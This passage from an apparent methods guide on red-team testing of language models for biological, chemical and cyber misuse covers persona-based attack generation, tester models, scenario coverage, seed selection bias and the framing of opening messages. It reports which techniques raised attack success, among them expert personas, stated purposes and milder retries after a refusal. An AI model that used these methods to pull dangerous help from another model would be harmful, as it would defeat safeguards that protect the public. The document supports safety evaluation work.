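In *Persona Teaming*, Deng, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested whether personas help a language model write better attacks. They started from RainbowPlus, an automated method that rewrites harmful requests by combining a risk category with an attack style, and added an instruction to rewrite each request as a particular person would. They wrote four personas by hand. Two were "red-teaming experts" (a political strategist and a historical revisionist), and two were everyday users (a stay-at-home mother and a yoga instructor).

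In other conditions, a model invented a persona to suit each request, scored how well the new and current personas fitted the request, and kept the higher-scoring one. Each condition produced 2,000 prompts from at most 150 HarmBench requests. GPT-4o wrote the prompts, answered them and judged the answers.

*PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on six target models from three developers, again using GPT-4o as writer and judge. Both studies measured success as the share of prompts that produced an unsafe answer. Their diversity score runs from 0 to 1 and rises as the prompts share fewer words.

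| Condition | Success, 2025 | Diversity, 2025 | Success, 2026 | Diversity, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RainbowPlus without personas | 11% | 0.61 | 15.3% | 0.59 |
| Political strategist | 18% | 0.49 | about 21% | 0.55 |
| Historical revisionist | 28% | 0.51 | 25.7% | 0.58 |
| Stay-at-home mother | 13% | 0.60 | 14.3% | 0.57 |
| Yoga instructor | 13% | 0.54 | 13.3% | 0.63 |
| Generated experts | 23% | 0.62 | 22.3% | 0.63 |
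| Generated everyday users | 15% | 0.67 | 16.0% | 0.67 |

Expert personas raised the success rate in both studies. A fixed expert made the prompts more alike, while generating a new expert for each request kept them varied. Everyday-user personas had less predictable effects. Across the six models, the yoga instructor raised diversity but lowered success. In 2025, when the researchers used generated everyday users without RainbowPlus's own rewriting instructions, diversity also rose, to 0.66, and success fell to 8%. An evaluator who kept only the personas with high success rates would discard both the yoga instructor and the generated everyday users, and lose the diversity they add.

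The diversity score measures vocabulary, so a higher value doesn't mean that the prompts cover more dangerous topics. A fixed persona also lowers the score almost automatically, because every prompt contains words from the same person's life.

Results for a single persona are unstable. The yoga instructor's prompts were less varied than the baseline's in 2025 and more varied in 2026. Both fixed everyday users had slightly more success than the baseline in the first study and slightly less in the second. With 2,000 prompts per condition, a gap of two percentage points is about the largest that chance would plausibly produce even if the prompts were independent, and many are variants of the same request. The two hand-written experts were ten points apart in 2025, although they belonged to the same type. An evaluator therefore needs several personas per profile and should report how much their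 results vary.

Deng and colleagues suggest that everyday circumstances such as age, job and family make prompts more varied, while an explicit motive makes them more successful. If so, the purpose field affects the success rate most, which is another reason to take it from the threat model. But the expert personas also had special skills, which may explain some of their success. The researchers also attribute the historical revisionist's success to a way of framing requests that closely resembles an existing RainbowPlus attack style. Running the same persona with and without a stated motive would be a cleaner test.

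These experiments search for failures, and the automatic method picks a persona to suit the request. An evaluator who starts from a threat model instead picks the person first and then asks what that person would request. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not design the method to imitate how real people with these backgrounds would attack a model. Its success rates therefore do not estimate what real yoga instructors or political strategists would achieve. The HarmBench requests also cover many harms besides weapons and hacking, and all six target models date from 2025 or earlier.

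Some of the generated personas were stereotypes. One of 11 industry practitioners who tried an interactive version in 2026 said most of its prompts sounded like outsiders describing a group rather than members of it. Deng and colleagues recommend describing what a persona does and has experienced instead of generalizing about their group. They also advise evaluators to check who is missing from the whole pool, and to report the personas that failed to elicit harm along with those that succeeded. They see a persona's identity as a way to test whether safeguards work equally well for everyone, not as evidence about who is dangerous. Stereotypes also make refusal rates less informative, because a model that usually refuses a caricatured extremist who gives himself away in every message may still help an attacker who doesn't talk like that.

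### Who plays the persona

| Player | Cost | Repeatability | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain expert acting a role | High, because few people qualify | Low, because experts follow different hunches | Asks questions that a less trained attacker would not think of |
| Recruited novice | High, mostly for recruitment and supervision | Low, because participants learn as they go | Lacks the attacker's motivation and patience |
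| Tester model | Low per conversation | High if its version and settings stay fixed | Knows too much and cooperates too easily |

Experts are well suited to playing expert personas because they notice when an answer is wrong and know what to ask next. They are less suited to playing beginners, because they can't easily forget which details matter. They are also scarce. Gupta and colleagues recruited 46 technical experts and 32 specialists in terrorist and criminal tactics, and used all of them to grade plans. If the same people also played personas, they would have less time for grading and might grade conversations they had shaped.

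Novices have the right gaps in their knowledge without having to pretend, but finding them is slow. Amazon's study invited over 7,000 people, of whom more than 2,000 registered. The researchers checked every registration by hand and ended up with 527 usable participants, about 7.5% of those invited. They spread people with different amounts of chatbot experience evenly across the groups. A test with human players should do the same, since practice with chatbots could easily affect the result. Someone who has worked through topic 1 with one model is no longer a novice for the next, so comparing several models requires new people for each one.

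Human players may also hold back. In the 2026 user study, 10 of the 11 practitioners wrote at least one persona based on themselves. Deng and colleagues observed that people writing as "I" were more reluctant to escalate towards harmful content than people writing about a third person. An evaluator can reduce this by asking the player what the researcher would type next, rather than asking them to become the researcher. The study was too small to show how large the effect is.

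Tester models make large numbers of attempts practical. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the testing company Gray Swan ran an attacker model against Beam, Reflection AI's open-weight model, with up to 200 attempts per scenario, or up to 10,000 for the 50 biology scenarios alone. Each scenario description lists a subject area, a target and the step where the attacker is stuck, but no persona. Gray Swan trained its attacker model on a wide range of strategies to approximate a skilled human attacker.

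This set-up suits a search for weaknesses. The attacker broke through in fewer than half of the biology and chemistry scenarios, but found a working path in most of the cyber scenarios. Such a test can't show whether the lone researcher would have found the same path, because nothing limits the attacker to what the researcher knows. The attacker's training can also favour some target models over others. In a related test of hidden instructions in documents, Gray Swan used an attacker it had trained against Claude models, and Reflection AI warns readers to compare models with caution.

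An evaluator can also have people write the conversations once and send the same messages to every model. Reflection AI did this with conversations bought from three outside suppliers, 100 for each of 15 categories of harm. The wording is then human and repeatable. But the persona can't react to the model's answers, so a fixed script can't test the persona's patience or its response to a refusal.

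### How simulated people differ from real ones

Most measurements of simulated users come from customer service and education. They are still useful here because the tester model also plays a role.

The largest comparison is by Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They used a benchmark in which an AI agent handles requests from airline and shop customers. A total of 451 people played the customers in 165 tasks, and 31 language models played the same customers with the same agent. For each behaviour, the researchers compared its frequency *M* among simulated users with its frequency *H* among people:

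score = 100 × 2 min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*).

A score of 100 means that simulated users and people show a behaviour equally often. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3% of theirs, for a score of 48. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29.0% of people's, for a score of 7. Zhou and colleagues averaged such scores into four measures of behaviour. They added a fifth measure for how closely the agent's success rates with simulated users matched its success rates with people, and a sixth for how closely the two groups' ratings of the agent matched. The best simulated user averaged 76.0 out of 100 across all six measures, compared with 92.7 when separate groups of people were compared with one another in the same way.

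Simulated customers also tended to give complete information at once and to change course politely when the agent made a mistake, whereas real people complained. This made the agent's job easier, and it completed up to 77.8% of tasks with simulated users, compared with 63.6% with people. Models with better general abilities were not reliably better at imitating people, and four models trained specifically for such roles scored between 46.9 and 67.2.

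Zhou and colleagues tried to correct the differences between the model's habits and human ones by describing them in the persona and telling the model to avoid them. On 50 tasks with GPT-5-mini, some habits moved closer to human ones, but the overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The experiment was small and tested only one prompt, so another might work better. Even so, an evaluator who corrects one habit has to measure the others again.

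In a dangerous-knowledge test, the same habits could bias the result in either direction. A polite persona who accepts the first refusal makes the target model look safer than it is. A persona who supplies every relevant detail at once might prompt an earlier refusal, or might get a more precise answer than a vague human question would. The customer-service figures therefore can't be used to correct the result. They also come from people who were playing a role. The 92.7 figure measures how closely paid participants in the United States resembled one another, and nobody has a comparable set of conversations with real attackers.

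Tester models are particularly bad at playing someone who loses patience. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that the simulated user usually can't decline the goal, because the instructions fix what the user wants. It also describes a shopping study in which Google told simulated customers to quit if they became too annoyed, but their behaviour still differed from that of real customers. If a persona is supposed to lose interest, it is safer to have the test software end the conversation after a set number of refusals than to rely on the tester model's judgement.

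### When the player knows too much

A tester model that plays a novice usually knows more about the subject than the novice does. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) calls this the "competence paradox". Telling the model to act like a beginner doesn't remove what it has learned, which still shapes its reasoning. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (2026), a study of simulated schoolchildren, uses the term "competence leakage" for knowledge or reasoning that does not fit the assigned level.

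Besides making a novice sound clever, leakage can erase the differences between personas. *HACHIMI-II* (2026) reports that the model's own ability determines the level of the simulated student, that differences between students largely disappear, and that the model rarely reproduces real mistakes. In a red-teaming study, the novice and the partly trained persona could have the same success rate simply because the same model was asking the questions. An evaluator might wrongly conclude that expertise doesn't matter.

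Style can also reveal that a model is playing the persona. *StudentSim* (2026) cites research in which teachers found simulated students too attentive, too sophisticated in their language, emotionally flat and inconsistent from one message to the next.

Education researchers have proposed several remedies. *Towards Valid Student Simulation* recommends writing down the limits of the character's competence and updating them as the character learns. Beyond those limits, the simulated student should neither take an expert's shortcuts nor make random errors. *HACHIMI-II* gives the model a description of a learner and asks it to predict what the learner would do next instead of playing the part. The model's extra knowledge helps with this task. The method resembles the third-person instruction for human players, though the reason for it is different. *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning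 and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026) changes what the model knows, which requires access to its weights. Prediction is easier to try first because it needs only a different prompt, but an evaluator would have to check that it works for attackers as well as for pupils.

A tester model may also refuse to play the attacker, since its developer trained it to avoid helping with harm. The evaluator should record these refusals separately. Suppose an evaluator plans 100 conversations, the tester model refuses 20, and 8 of the other 80 attacks succeed. The success rate is 10% if the evaluator leaves out the refusals and 8% if they count as failed attacks. It would have been 28% if the tester had played all 20 and every attack had succeeded. The missing conversations probably aren't a random sample, because a tester model is most likely to refuse the most dangerous topics. A developer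 can use a helpful-only model as the tester, but outside evaluators generally don't have one.

### Checking the persona before the main test

A blind identification test shows whether the personas differ in practice. The evaluator removes names and direct statements of identity from a set of transcripts and asks raters to match each one to a persona from a list. Suppose raters choose among four personas for 60 transcripts and get 39 right, or 65%. The 95% confidence interval is about 52% to 76%, well above the 25% expected from guessing. But if raters keep confusing the novice with the partly trained person, the evaluator can't attribute a difference in those two personas' results to their training.

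A high score doesn't prove that the personas are realistic, because caricatures are the easiest to recognize. Someone who teaches or works with people from the relevant background should also read the transcripts and mark anything such a person would not say.

A language model can help review transcripts, but people need to check its verdicts. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a model judge gave simulated users a higher average quality score than the reference dialogues (0.851 against 0.772), partly because the simulated conversations were longer and the scoring rules rewarded follow-up questions. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) compared a model judge with human labels on pairs of simulated conversations. The human label agreed with the judge in 33 of 41 pairs (80.5%) when the judge's scores differed by one point, and in 97.4% of pairs when they differed by at least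 three. These figures exclude the hardest cases, the pairs that the judge scored equally. People should read at least the transcripts with close scores.

To test for leakage, a subject expert lists the ideas that the persona should not know at the start. A reader then marks every message in which the persona uses one of them before the target model has introduced it. Later uses don't count, because a novice may use a term that the model has just explained. If 12 of 100 conversations with a novice persona succeed, and in seven of them the persona used a listed idea first, only the other five are good evidence about a novice. The evaluator should correct the persona and repeat all 100 conversations, because deleting the seven would leave a selected sample.

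The evaluator can also check for leakage before raising any dangerous topic, by asking the persona harmless questions from the same field and comparing its answers with those of real people who fit the profile. If the people get 40% right and the persona 90%, the persona isn't a novice. The wrong answers should also resemble the people's, since a persona could match their score by making random errors. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* recreated cases of leakage under four matched conditions, from single questions to longer conversations. An evaluator can likewise ask some questions on their own and others late in a conversation, when the persona may have drifted towards expertise.

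Finally, two players can play the same persona in the same scenarios against the same target model. In a hypothetical test of 40 scenarios, both players succeed in four, both fail in 28, player A alone succeeds in six, and player B alone succeeds in two. They agree in 80% of scenarios, but some of that agreement is expected by chance. A succeeds in 25% of scenarios and B in 15%, so if their results were independent, they would agree in 0.25 × 0.15 + 0.75 × 0.85 = 67.5% of scenarios. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance, is (0.80 − 0.675) / (1 − 0.675) ≈ 0.38, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

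Some of this disagreement may come from the target model, whose answers vary, so player A should play the scenarios twice. If A's two runs match each other no better than they match B's, the persona description is probably precise enough. If they match each other much better, the description leaves too many decisions to the player.

The most useful comparison is between a person and the tester model that will run the main test, because two copies of one model could agree closely just by sharing the same faults. Repeating every scenario with people would cancel the savings from using a model, so Zhou and colleagues suggest giving people a smaller set that covers every domain and includes both easy and hard tasks. If the person and the tester model rank the target models differently on that set, the evaluator shouldn't use the tester model's ranking to make claims about human attackers.

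## Choosing topics and context seeds to cover the risk

Each test conversation develops from a short brief called a context seed, so the test will miss any part of the risk that the evaluators' chosen seeds don't cover.

### What a claim of coverage means

An evaluator has to define the space of possible scenarios before claiming to cover it. The usual dimensions are the topic, the step towards harm, the attacker and the setting, meaning how the persona uses the model (for example, in a chat window or as an agent that can run software). Readers can check a claim that a test has at least five scenarios for each of the 16 combinations of four topics and four steps, but not a claim that it "covers biological misuse".

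A large number of prompts doesn't guarantee coverage, since a thousand questions about step A don't test step B. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that answers only 25% of a long list of questions. If those answers together amount to fairly complete instructions for one task, the low score understates the danger. Conversely, if 10 or 20 questions all depend on the same piece of knowledge, a model that learns it will appear to have improved much more than it has.

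Evaluators are most likely to forget to vary the setting, such as whether the model answers a single question or works as an agent. Reflection AI gave its model Beam 398 high-risk biology requests as single questions, and Beam refused 64.6% of them. When Beam worked as an agent on two multi-step biology tasks with possible harmful uses, it refused once in 28 completed attempts at one task and never at the other. The tasks also differed from the questions in subject and wording, so the setting may not explain the whole gap. Still, testing only with single questions would have made Beam look much safer.

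### Three ways to divide the space

The most detailed published structure is the Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework, by Ackerman and colleagues at Frontier Design Group and Nemesys Insights. Nemesys Insights also worked on Amazon's study with human participants. The pilot version of the framework covers only bacterial weapons. Ten biosecurity experts helped to divide the process, from the attacker's initial decision to the attack itself, into nine categories and 27 elements, and then identified 117 tasks within them. The tasks include laboratory work and practical matters such as avoiding detection. Ackerman and colleagues asked for tasks that were specific to biological attacks and would stay relevant for at least five years. They restrict the ordered task list to vetted users because it could serve as a blueprint for an attack.

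Seven experts and eight people with little or no technical background in biology then wrote questions that an attacker might ask in order to complete each task. At least three people, including one expert, worked on every task, and five worked on each task where the experts expected AI to help most. Together they wrote 2,991 questions, which the researchers call queries. The researchers removed those that were incomprehensible or easy to answer without AI, merged equivalent ones, and set aside those that applied to terrorism in general, which left 1,361.

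The framework is supposed to account for attackers of different ability, but it reflects ability only through who wrote the queries. The experts labelled each task by whether it was essential, whether it was technical or operational, and how much AI might help. They did not label tasks by attacker ability, so an evaluator who wants to test only what a novice would ask has to add that label. The non-expert writers are also an imperfect substitute for novices, since several were graduate students of terrorism or nonproliferation and knew how to research a subject.

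Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II*, turned this structure into a test. They collected over 7,000 candidate prompts from prompt writers, red-teaming exercises and existing test sets, and kept 1,010 after removing duplicates, poor-quality items and prompts that would not reveal uplift. The final set concentrates on requests where a model could provide uplift, so the share of prompts a model answers doesn't estimate how often it would help with everything an attacker might ask.

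A structure like this can include only what its designers think of. Ackerman and colleagues point out that, to their knowledge, nobody involved had planned a biological attack, and that real attackers may have stronger reasons to find unusual routes. It therefore makes sense to reserve part of the testing budget for free exploration and to add what testers find to the structure.

*ABC-Bench*, by Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) at the biosecurity organization SecureBio, covers far less ground, but its tasks are connected. An AI agent has to use software tools to carry out three tasks that correspond to steps on one possible route to a biological hazard. Liu and colleagues recommend this design, which they call a risk chain, because results for the separate steps can help estimate whether a model could complete the whole route. They acknowledge that their three tasks leave out some steps.

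Suppose a route has three necessary steps and a model succeeds at them in 90%, 80% and 30% of attempts. Its average is 67%, but if the steps are independent, it completes all three only 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 ≈ 22% of the time. An attacker who can already do the third step needs the model only for the other two, which it completes 72% of the time. The model is therefore much more useful to that attacker than to one who needs help with every step, and the average doesn't show this difference.

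How often a model refuses also varies along the chain. Claude Opus 4.6 refused every attempt at one of the three tasks, more than half of the attempts at another, and none at the third, programming a laboratory robot. A test with only one of these tasks could have found a refusal rate anywhere from 0% to 100%, depending on the task. An attacker who is refused at one step may also turn to another model or a textbook for just that step, so the steps that a model does help with still matter.

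Gray Swan's scenarios for Beam, as Reflection AI describes them, have a flatter structure: a subject area, a target and the step where the attacker is stuck. For cyber, Gray Swan could use an existing public catalogue of hacking techniques, MITRE's ATT&CK. The cyber scenarios also specify the piece of work the attacker wants and, for industrial systems, the sector under attack.

The size of the biology set is unclear. Reflection AI reports 50 scenarios, but the counts for the six subject areas add up to 150 "tasks". The set these counts describe must have more than 50 scenarios, because it has 82 different targets and each scenario has only one. The chemistry set has the same mismatch, with 50 scenarios and 150 tasks. Most likely, Gray Swan had a pool of 150 tasks in each field and ran 50 of them, though the description of the test doesn't say so. In that case, the published counts describe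 the whole pool and don't show what the test covered. If Gray Swan ran all 150, the limit of 200 attempts per scenario allowed up to 30,000 attempts in biology instead of 10,000.

A model judge grades each biology attempt on five or six weighted criteria worth 18 points in total, and an attempt succeeds if it scores at least 13 (72%). The criteria cover the whole workflow as well as details specific to the target, so the pass mark suits an attacker who needs fairly complete instructions. An answer that supplies only one detail worth four points would fail, although that detail may be all that someone who has completed the other steps needs. To represent the lone researcher who is stuck on step C, the evaluator would need a rubric for step C alone.

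### Choosing which combinations to test

Testers who choose their own attacks return to the same few ideas, and in the study by Ganguli and colleagues, a small group of testers produced most of the attacks. Google DeepMind's *STAR* (2024) addressed this by generating instructions for human testers from parameters such as the rule to attack and the demographic group to target. DeepMind reported better coverage of the risks and more detailed information about failures at no extra cost. *STAR* covered social harms such as hate speech and stereotypes, but an evaluator can assign topics, steps and attackers in the same way for dangerous-knowledge requests, whether the tester is a person or a model.

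The number of combinations grows quickly. Four topics, four steps, three attackers, three settings and three kinds of opening message give 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 432 possible scenarios. Software testers face the same problem with program settings, and they often test a much smaller set in which every *pair* of values occurs at least once. Here, 16 scenarios are enough, and no smaller set would work because the topics and steps alone form 16 pairs.

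The table shows one such set. The letters stand for the attacker (N for novice, P for partly trained person, E for expert team) and the setting (C for plain chat, S for chat with web search, T for software tools). The number stands for the kind of opening.

| | Step A | Step B | Step C | Step D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic 1 | N, C, 1 | P, T, 2 | E, S, 2 | P, S, 3 |
| Topic 2 | P, S, 2 | N, S, 3 | E, T, 1 | E, C, 3 |
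| Topic 3 | E, T, 3 | E, C, 2 | N, S, 1 | P, C, 1 |
| Topic 4 | P, T, 1 | E, S, 1 | P, C, 3 | N, T, 2 |

Every attacker, setting and opening appears with every topic and step, and with every option in the other two categories. There are 115 different pairs. If the target model always fails when a novice has software tools, the scenario for topic 4 and step D will reveal it.

The set can miss failures that need three factors at once. Suppose the model complies only when a *novice* asks about *topic 2* with *software tools*. The table includes a novice asking about topic 2 with web search, an expert team asking about topic 2 with software tools, and a novice asking about topic 4 with software tools. These scenarios cover all three pairs but never trigger the failure. The 16 scenarios include 160 of the 387 possible combinations of three values, or 41%. Including all of them would take at least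 48 scenarios, since the topics, steps and attackers alone form 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 combinations.

Testing settings in pairs works well for ordinary software because many faults depend on only one or two settings. That is less safe to assume for language models, which respond to the meaning of the whole conversation. An evaluator who suspects that a particular three-way combination matters should add it by hand. A novice with tools is an obvious candidate if the tools could make up for the novice's missing knowledge.

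Many pairs occur only once in the table, so a single conversation per scenario is not enough. If a pair makes the model fail 30% of the time, one conversation will miss the failure 70% of the time, but ten conversations will find it about 97% of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁰). Each scenario also contains ten pairs, so the evaluator can't tell from a failure alone what caused it. To find out, the evaluator can repeat the scenario and change one value at a time.

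Some combinations make no sense, such as an expert team asking for an explanation of a beginner's step. Deleting such a scenario would also remove pairs that no other scenario contains, so the evaluator should replace it with one or more plausible scenarios that restore those pairs.

### Writing the seeds

Each chosen combination still needs a written brief. Anthropic's tool Petri has the best-documented procedure for writing one. Few of its seeds concern dangerous knowledge, but the procedure doesn't depend on the subject.

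According to Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), most of the work goes into brainstorming. The researchers collect ideas, including some that are not yet plausible, from real incidents, other safety research and conversations with colleagues. They then write rough seeds for the promising ideas and drop those that are redundant or unclear about what they measure. They run the drafts on a few models, read the transcripts to see whether the tester model behaved as intended, and revise the seeds where it did not. For a dangerous-knowledge test, writers can start brainstorming from the empty cells of the table, so that they don't keep adding seeds for combinations that already have many.

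According to Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts*, the tester model uses the finished seed, which the target model never sees, to plan the scenario. The tester also writes the target's system prompt and the first message, and invents the results of any tools.

A vague seed leaves the tester model to make up whatever is missing. Anthropic has found that the invented details are often unrealistic, and that adding concrete background frequently fixes this. When it first released Petri, Anthropic also observed that current models are not very good at inventing a strategy from nothing. Sometimes the missing information changes what the test measures. In one group of tests, the researchers wanted target models to decide independently whether to report wrongdoing. The tester model sometimes treated them as assistants and asked leading questions, so the test measured whether they followed instructions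 instead. Clearer guidance partly solved the problem.

A seed such as "find out whether the model helps with topic 1" has the same weakness. The tester model has to choose the step, the attacker and the setting, and it may make the same obvious choice in 50 conversations. A better seed specifies that the persona has finished step A, has failed twice at step B, can describe what went wrong, and knows nothing about step C.

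Too much detail probably causes different problems. If the seed prescribes every message, the tester model may send the fourth even when the target model's second answer has made it pointless. The conversations also all become versions of a single one, and their results depend heavily on how well the writer anticipated the target model. A detailed brief can even give a novice persona knowledge of step C that only the writer has. The seed should therefore fix the facts of the situation and leave the wording and reactions open.

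Even with a good seed, a conversation can drift from the topic the evaluator planned. In Petri, the tester model can return to an earlier point after a refusal and try a different approach. In an example from Meridian Labs, it drops the most alarming detail and asks for something milder. In a dangerous-knowledge test, the milder request might belong to step A when the seed was about step D. Suppose an evaluator writes 60 seeds, 15 for each of four steps, and ten of the conversations planned for step D end up on step A. The test then has 25 conversations about step A and five about step D. Evaluators should count the conversations about each step in the finished transcripts, because a count of seeds would still show 15 for each.

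Some conversations fail altogether. Petri's judge separately scores whether the tester model carried out a valid scenario, whether the conversation got stuck in a loop, and how realistic the set-up was. Evaluators who use these scores to discard bad conversations should check which cells those conversations came from. If most concern the same topic, the remaining set no longer covers the space as planned.

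### Near-duplicates and measures of diversity

*Inspect Petri*, Meridian Labs' documentation for the current version of the tool, offers more than 170 ready-made seeds, tagged by subject. Many more are easy to produce, since Anthropic found that models are good at turning one seed into a set of similar variants. Variants show whether a result depends on small details of the situation, but they add very little coverage, and counting them as independent makes the results look more precise than they are.

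A standard correction from survey statistics gives the number of independent seeds that a set of variants is worth:

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*),

where *n* is the number of seeds, *m* the number of variants in each family, and *ρ* the correlation between results within a family. If 100 seeds consist of 20 originals with five versions each and the correlation is 0.5, they are worth about 100 / 3 ≈ 33 independent seeds. The confidence interval is then about 1.7 times as wide as a calculation with 100 seeds would suggest.

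To find near-duplicates, evaluators can compare the words of two seeds or use an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Both methods can wrongly match seeds that differ only in saying "step B" or "step C" and so belong to different cells, and both can miss seeds that ask for the same thing with different characters and places. A person should therefore read the pairs that the software marks as similar and compare the seeds within each cell. Ackerman and colleagues had researchers do this step, either keeping one of several equivalent queries or combining them into a new one.

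A set can score well on word-based and embedding-based measures of diversity while half of its cells are empty, so counting the filled cells is more informative. It is also useful to know how evenly the seeds are spread, which the "effective number" of topics measures:

1 / (*p*₁² + *p*₂² + … + *p*ₖ²),

where each *p* is the share of seeds on one of the *k* topics. With four topics and equal shares, the result is 4. If 85% of the seeds concern one topic and 5% each of the others, it is only 1.4. The six subject areas in Reflection AI's biology counts have 36, 35, 33, 26, 19 and 1 tasks, which gives 4.8. The figure is fairly high, but it doesn't reveal that one whole area depends on a single task. The counts should therefore appear next to any summary score.

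### Weighting by likelihood or severity

An average over all scenarios weights each category by the number of scenarios in it. In the Biothreat framework, the two largest of the nine categories hold 547 of the 1,361 queries, or 40%, and the smallest holds 30. If a model answered every query in the smallest category and none in the others, its score would be 2.2% when each query counts equally and 11.1% when each category does. Categories have more queries where there are more tasks and where the writers had more ideas, and neither is a good measure of risk.

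Averages over very broad sets can also obscure how a model handles dangerous-knowledge requests. In Reflection AI's test with purchased conversations, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.6 refused or redirected an average of 72.4% of harmful requests across all 15 categories of harm, but only 56.4% across the three categories of chemical, biological, and radiological and nuclear weapons. The lower average is the relevant one for assessing dangerous-knowledge risk.

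The evaluator can choose the weights deliberately and doesn't have to run scenarios in proportion to them. Suppose topic 1 makes up 5% of the dangerous requests that the evaluator expects. A proportional sample of 200 scenarios would include only 10 on topic 1, too few to learn much about it. The evaluator can instead run 50 scenarios on topic 1 and 150 on the others, then apply the weights afterwards. In the next table, which uses invented numbers, the model fails in 10 of the 50 scenarios on topic 1 (20%) and in 3 of the 150 others (2%).

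| Weighting | Weight of topic 1 | Overall result |
|---|---|---|
| Every scenario counts equally | 25% | 6.5% |
| By expected likelihood | 5% | 2.9% |
| By likelihood and severity, if a success on topic 1 is 20 times as harmful | 51% | 11.2% |

Only the likelihood-weighted figure estimates a failure rate in expected use, and it is no better than the guess behind the 5%. The severity-weighted figure is an index of harm, not the share of any real set of conversations. Its value depends mostly on the factor of 20, which has no good source. None of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues reviewed gave severity scores for its scenarios. Different weights can also change which of two models looks safer. The separate results for topic 1 and the other topics are more useful than any of the three totals, and readers can combine those results using their own weights.

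Weights can also guide how effort is divided. Ackerman and colleagues assigned more query writers to the tasks where their experts expected AI to help most, though they called these expectations "hardly a definitive judgment". This is a sensible use of an uncertain estimate, because a mistake wastes some of the writers' time but doesn't distort a published score.

### Seeds kept because an earlier model failed them

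Test writers naturally prefer seeds that produce failures. Anthropic sometimes tries draft seeds on older models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which misbehave more readily, to check that a seed can elicit the behaviour at all. This avoids wasting time on seeds that no model could fail. But if the evaluator keeps only the seeds that an older model failed, any comparison between that model and a new one will be biased.

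Part of the bias comes from chance. Suppose an old model has a 10% chance of failing on each of 200 seeds. One run of each seed produces about 20 failures, and the evaluator keeps those 20 seeds. If the evaluator also uses that run to score the old model, its failure rate on those seeds is 100%, but a fresh run would give about 10%. Reflection AI avoided this error in a test of whether a monitor can detect that something has influenced a model's answer. It generated 30 responses to each version of a question, used 18 to decide whether to keep the question, and calculated the score from the other 12.

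Fresh responses don't remove the rest of the bias, which comes from real differences between models. Suppose the old model reliably fails 20 of the 200 seeds, and a new model also fails 20, but only five of these are the same. Both models have a failure rate of 10%. If the evaluator keeps only the 20 seeds that the old model failed, the old model fails 100% of them every time the test is repeated, and the new one fails 25%. The new model looks four times safer although it is no safer, because the evaluator discarded the other 15 seeds that it fails.

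The simplest remedy is to judge draft seeds by whether the conversation was coherent and stayed on its topic and step, regardless of how the target model responded. If the evaluator needs to screen for failures, they can use several models from different developers outside the comparison. This reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, because a new model may share more weaknesses with some of the screening models than with others.

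Evaluators who have filtered their seeds can still correct the estimate if they saved the rejected ones. In the example, the filter rejected 180 seeds, and the new model fails on 15 of them. A random sample of 60 rejected seeds would contain about five of these failures, so the evaluator would estimate 15 among all 180. Adding the five failures among the selected seeds gives 20 out of 200, the correct rate of 10%.

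## Writing the opening message and planning the conversation

The target model has to infer who is asking, and why, from the conversation and any system prompt. Two evaluators can therefore start from the same seed for the lone researcher and measure different things. The researcher might announce a wish to hurt people in one test and ask a plain technical question in the other.

### What the first message reveals

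An opening message can reveal the asker's intent (whether they want to cause harm), their identity, their stated purpose, and how precisely they can name what they are missing. The stated purpose may be a lie, so it is treated separately from intent. The table lists common kinds of opening.

| Kind of opening | What the target model learns | What the test mainly measures |
|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful | The request and a harmful intent | Whether the model refuses when nothing is in doubt |
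| Bare technical question | Only the request | Whether the model recognizes a dangerous topic by itself |
| Ambiguous | Details that fit both harmful and legitimate use | Judgement about how much to give, and whether to ask for more |
| Stated legitimate purpose | A claim that the model can't check | How far such a claim changes the answer |
| Fiction or mock-up | The request inside a story or an example | Whether the model looks past the frame to the content |
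| Harmless start | A legitimate question from the same field | Whether the model notices a later change of direction |

Overtly harmful opening messages are the easiest to grade, because any real help is a failure. They are also the least like what a careful attacker would write, because a careful attacker has no reason to announce a crime. A model can do well on these messages and badly on less obvious requests, as Llama 3.1 405B did in Shanghai AI Lab's tests.

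When an opening message is ambiguous, the success criteria should state which parts of an answer are acceptable, since a flat refusal may be as wrong as a full answer. In surveillance tests for its June 2026 Claude Sonnet 5 system card, Anthropic saw the model build a scheme for profiling people and then decline to apply it to real social media posts. A judge who can only choose between "refused" and "complied" has no good label for that conversation.

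A vague question about topic 1 usually gets a general answer, which the judge counts as safe even though the persona never asked for the dangerous part. A very precise question tests the dangerous part directly, but a novice couldn't have written it. The persona's starting knowledge should therefore determine how specific the opening message is.

### Changing one feature at a time

If two openings differ in purpose, profession and tone at once, the evaluator can't tell which difference changed the result. A matched design avoids this by keeping the request the same and varying one feature of the user. Anthropic measures political even-handedness in a similar way, with 1,350 pairs of prompts that take opposing sides of the same topic. A grader model checks whether the target model engaged with both sides in comparable depth. Anthropic scores refusals separately, which matters because a model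 could treat both sides alike by refusing both.

The evaluator needs four versions to test every combination of two features. Suppose a persona always asks for step B of topic 1 in the same words. Depending on the version, the persona also mentions a relevant profession, gives a protective purpose such as preventing accidents, does both, or does neither. The table shows how often the target model gives a usable account of step B in 200 conversations per version. All the numbers are invented.

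| | No purpose stated | Protective purpose stated |
|---|---|---|
| **No profession stated** | 10% | 22% |
| **Relevant profession stated** | 16% | 40% |

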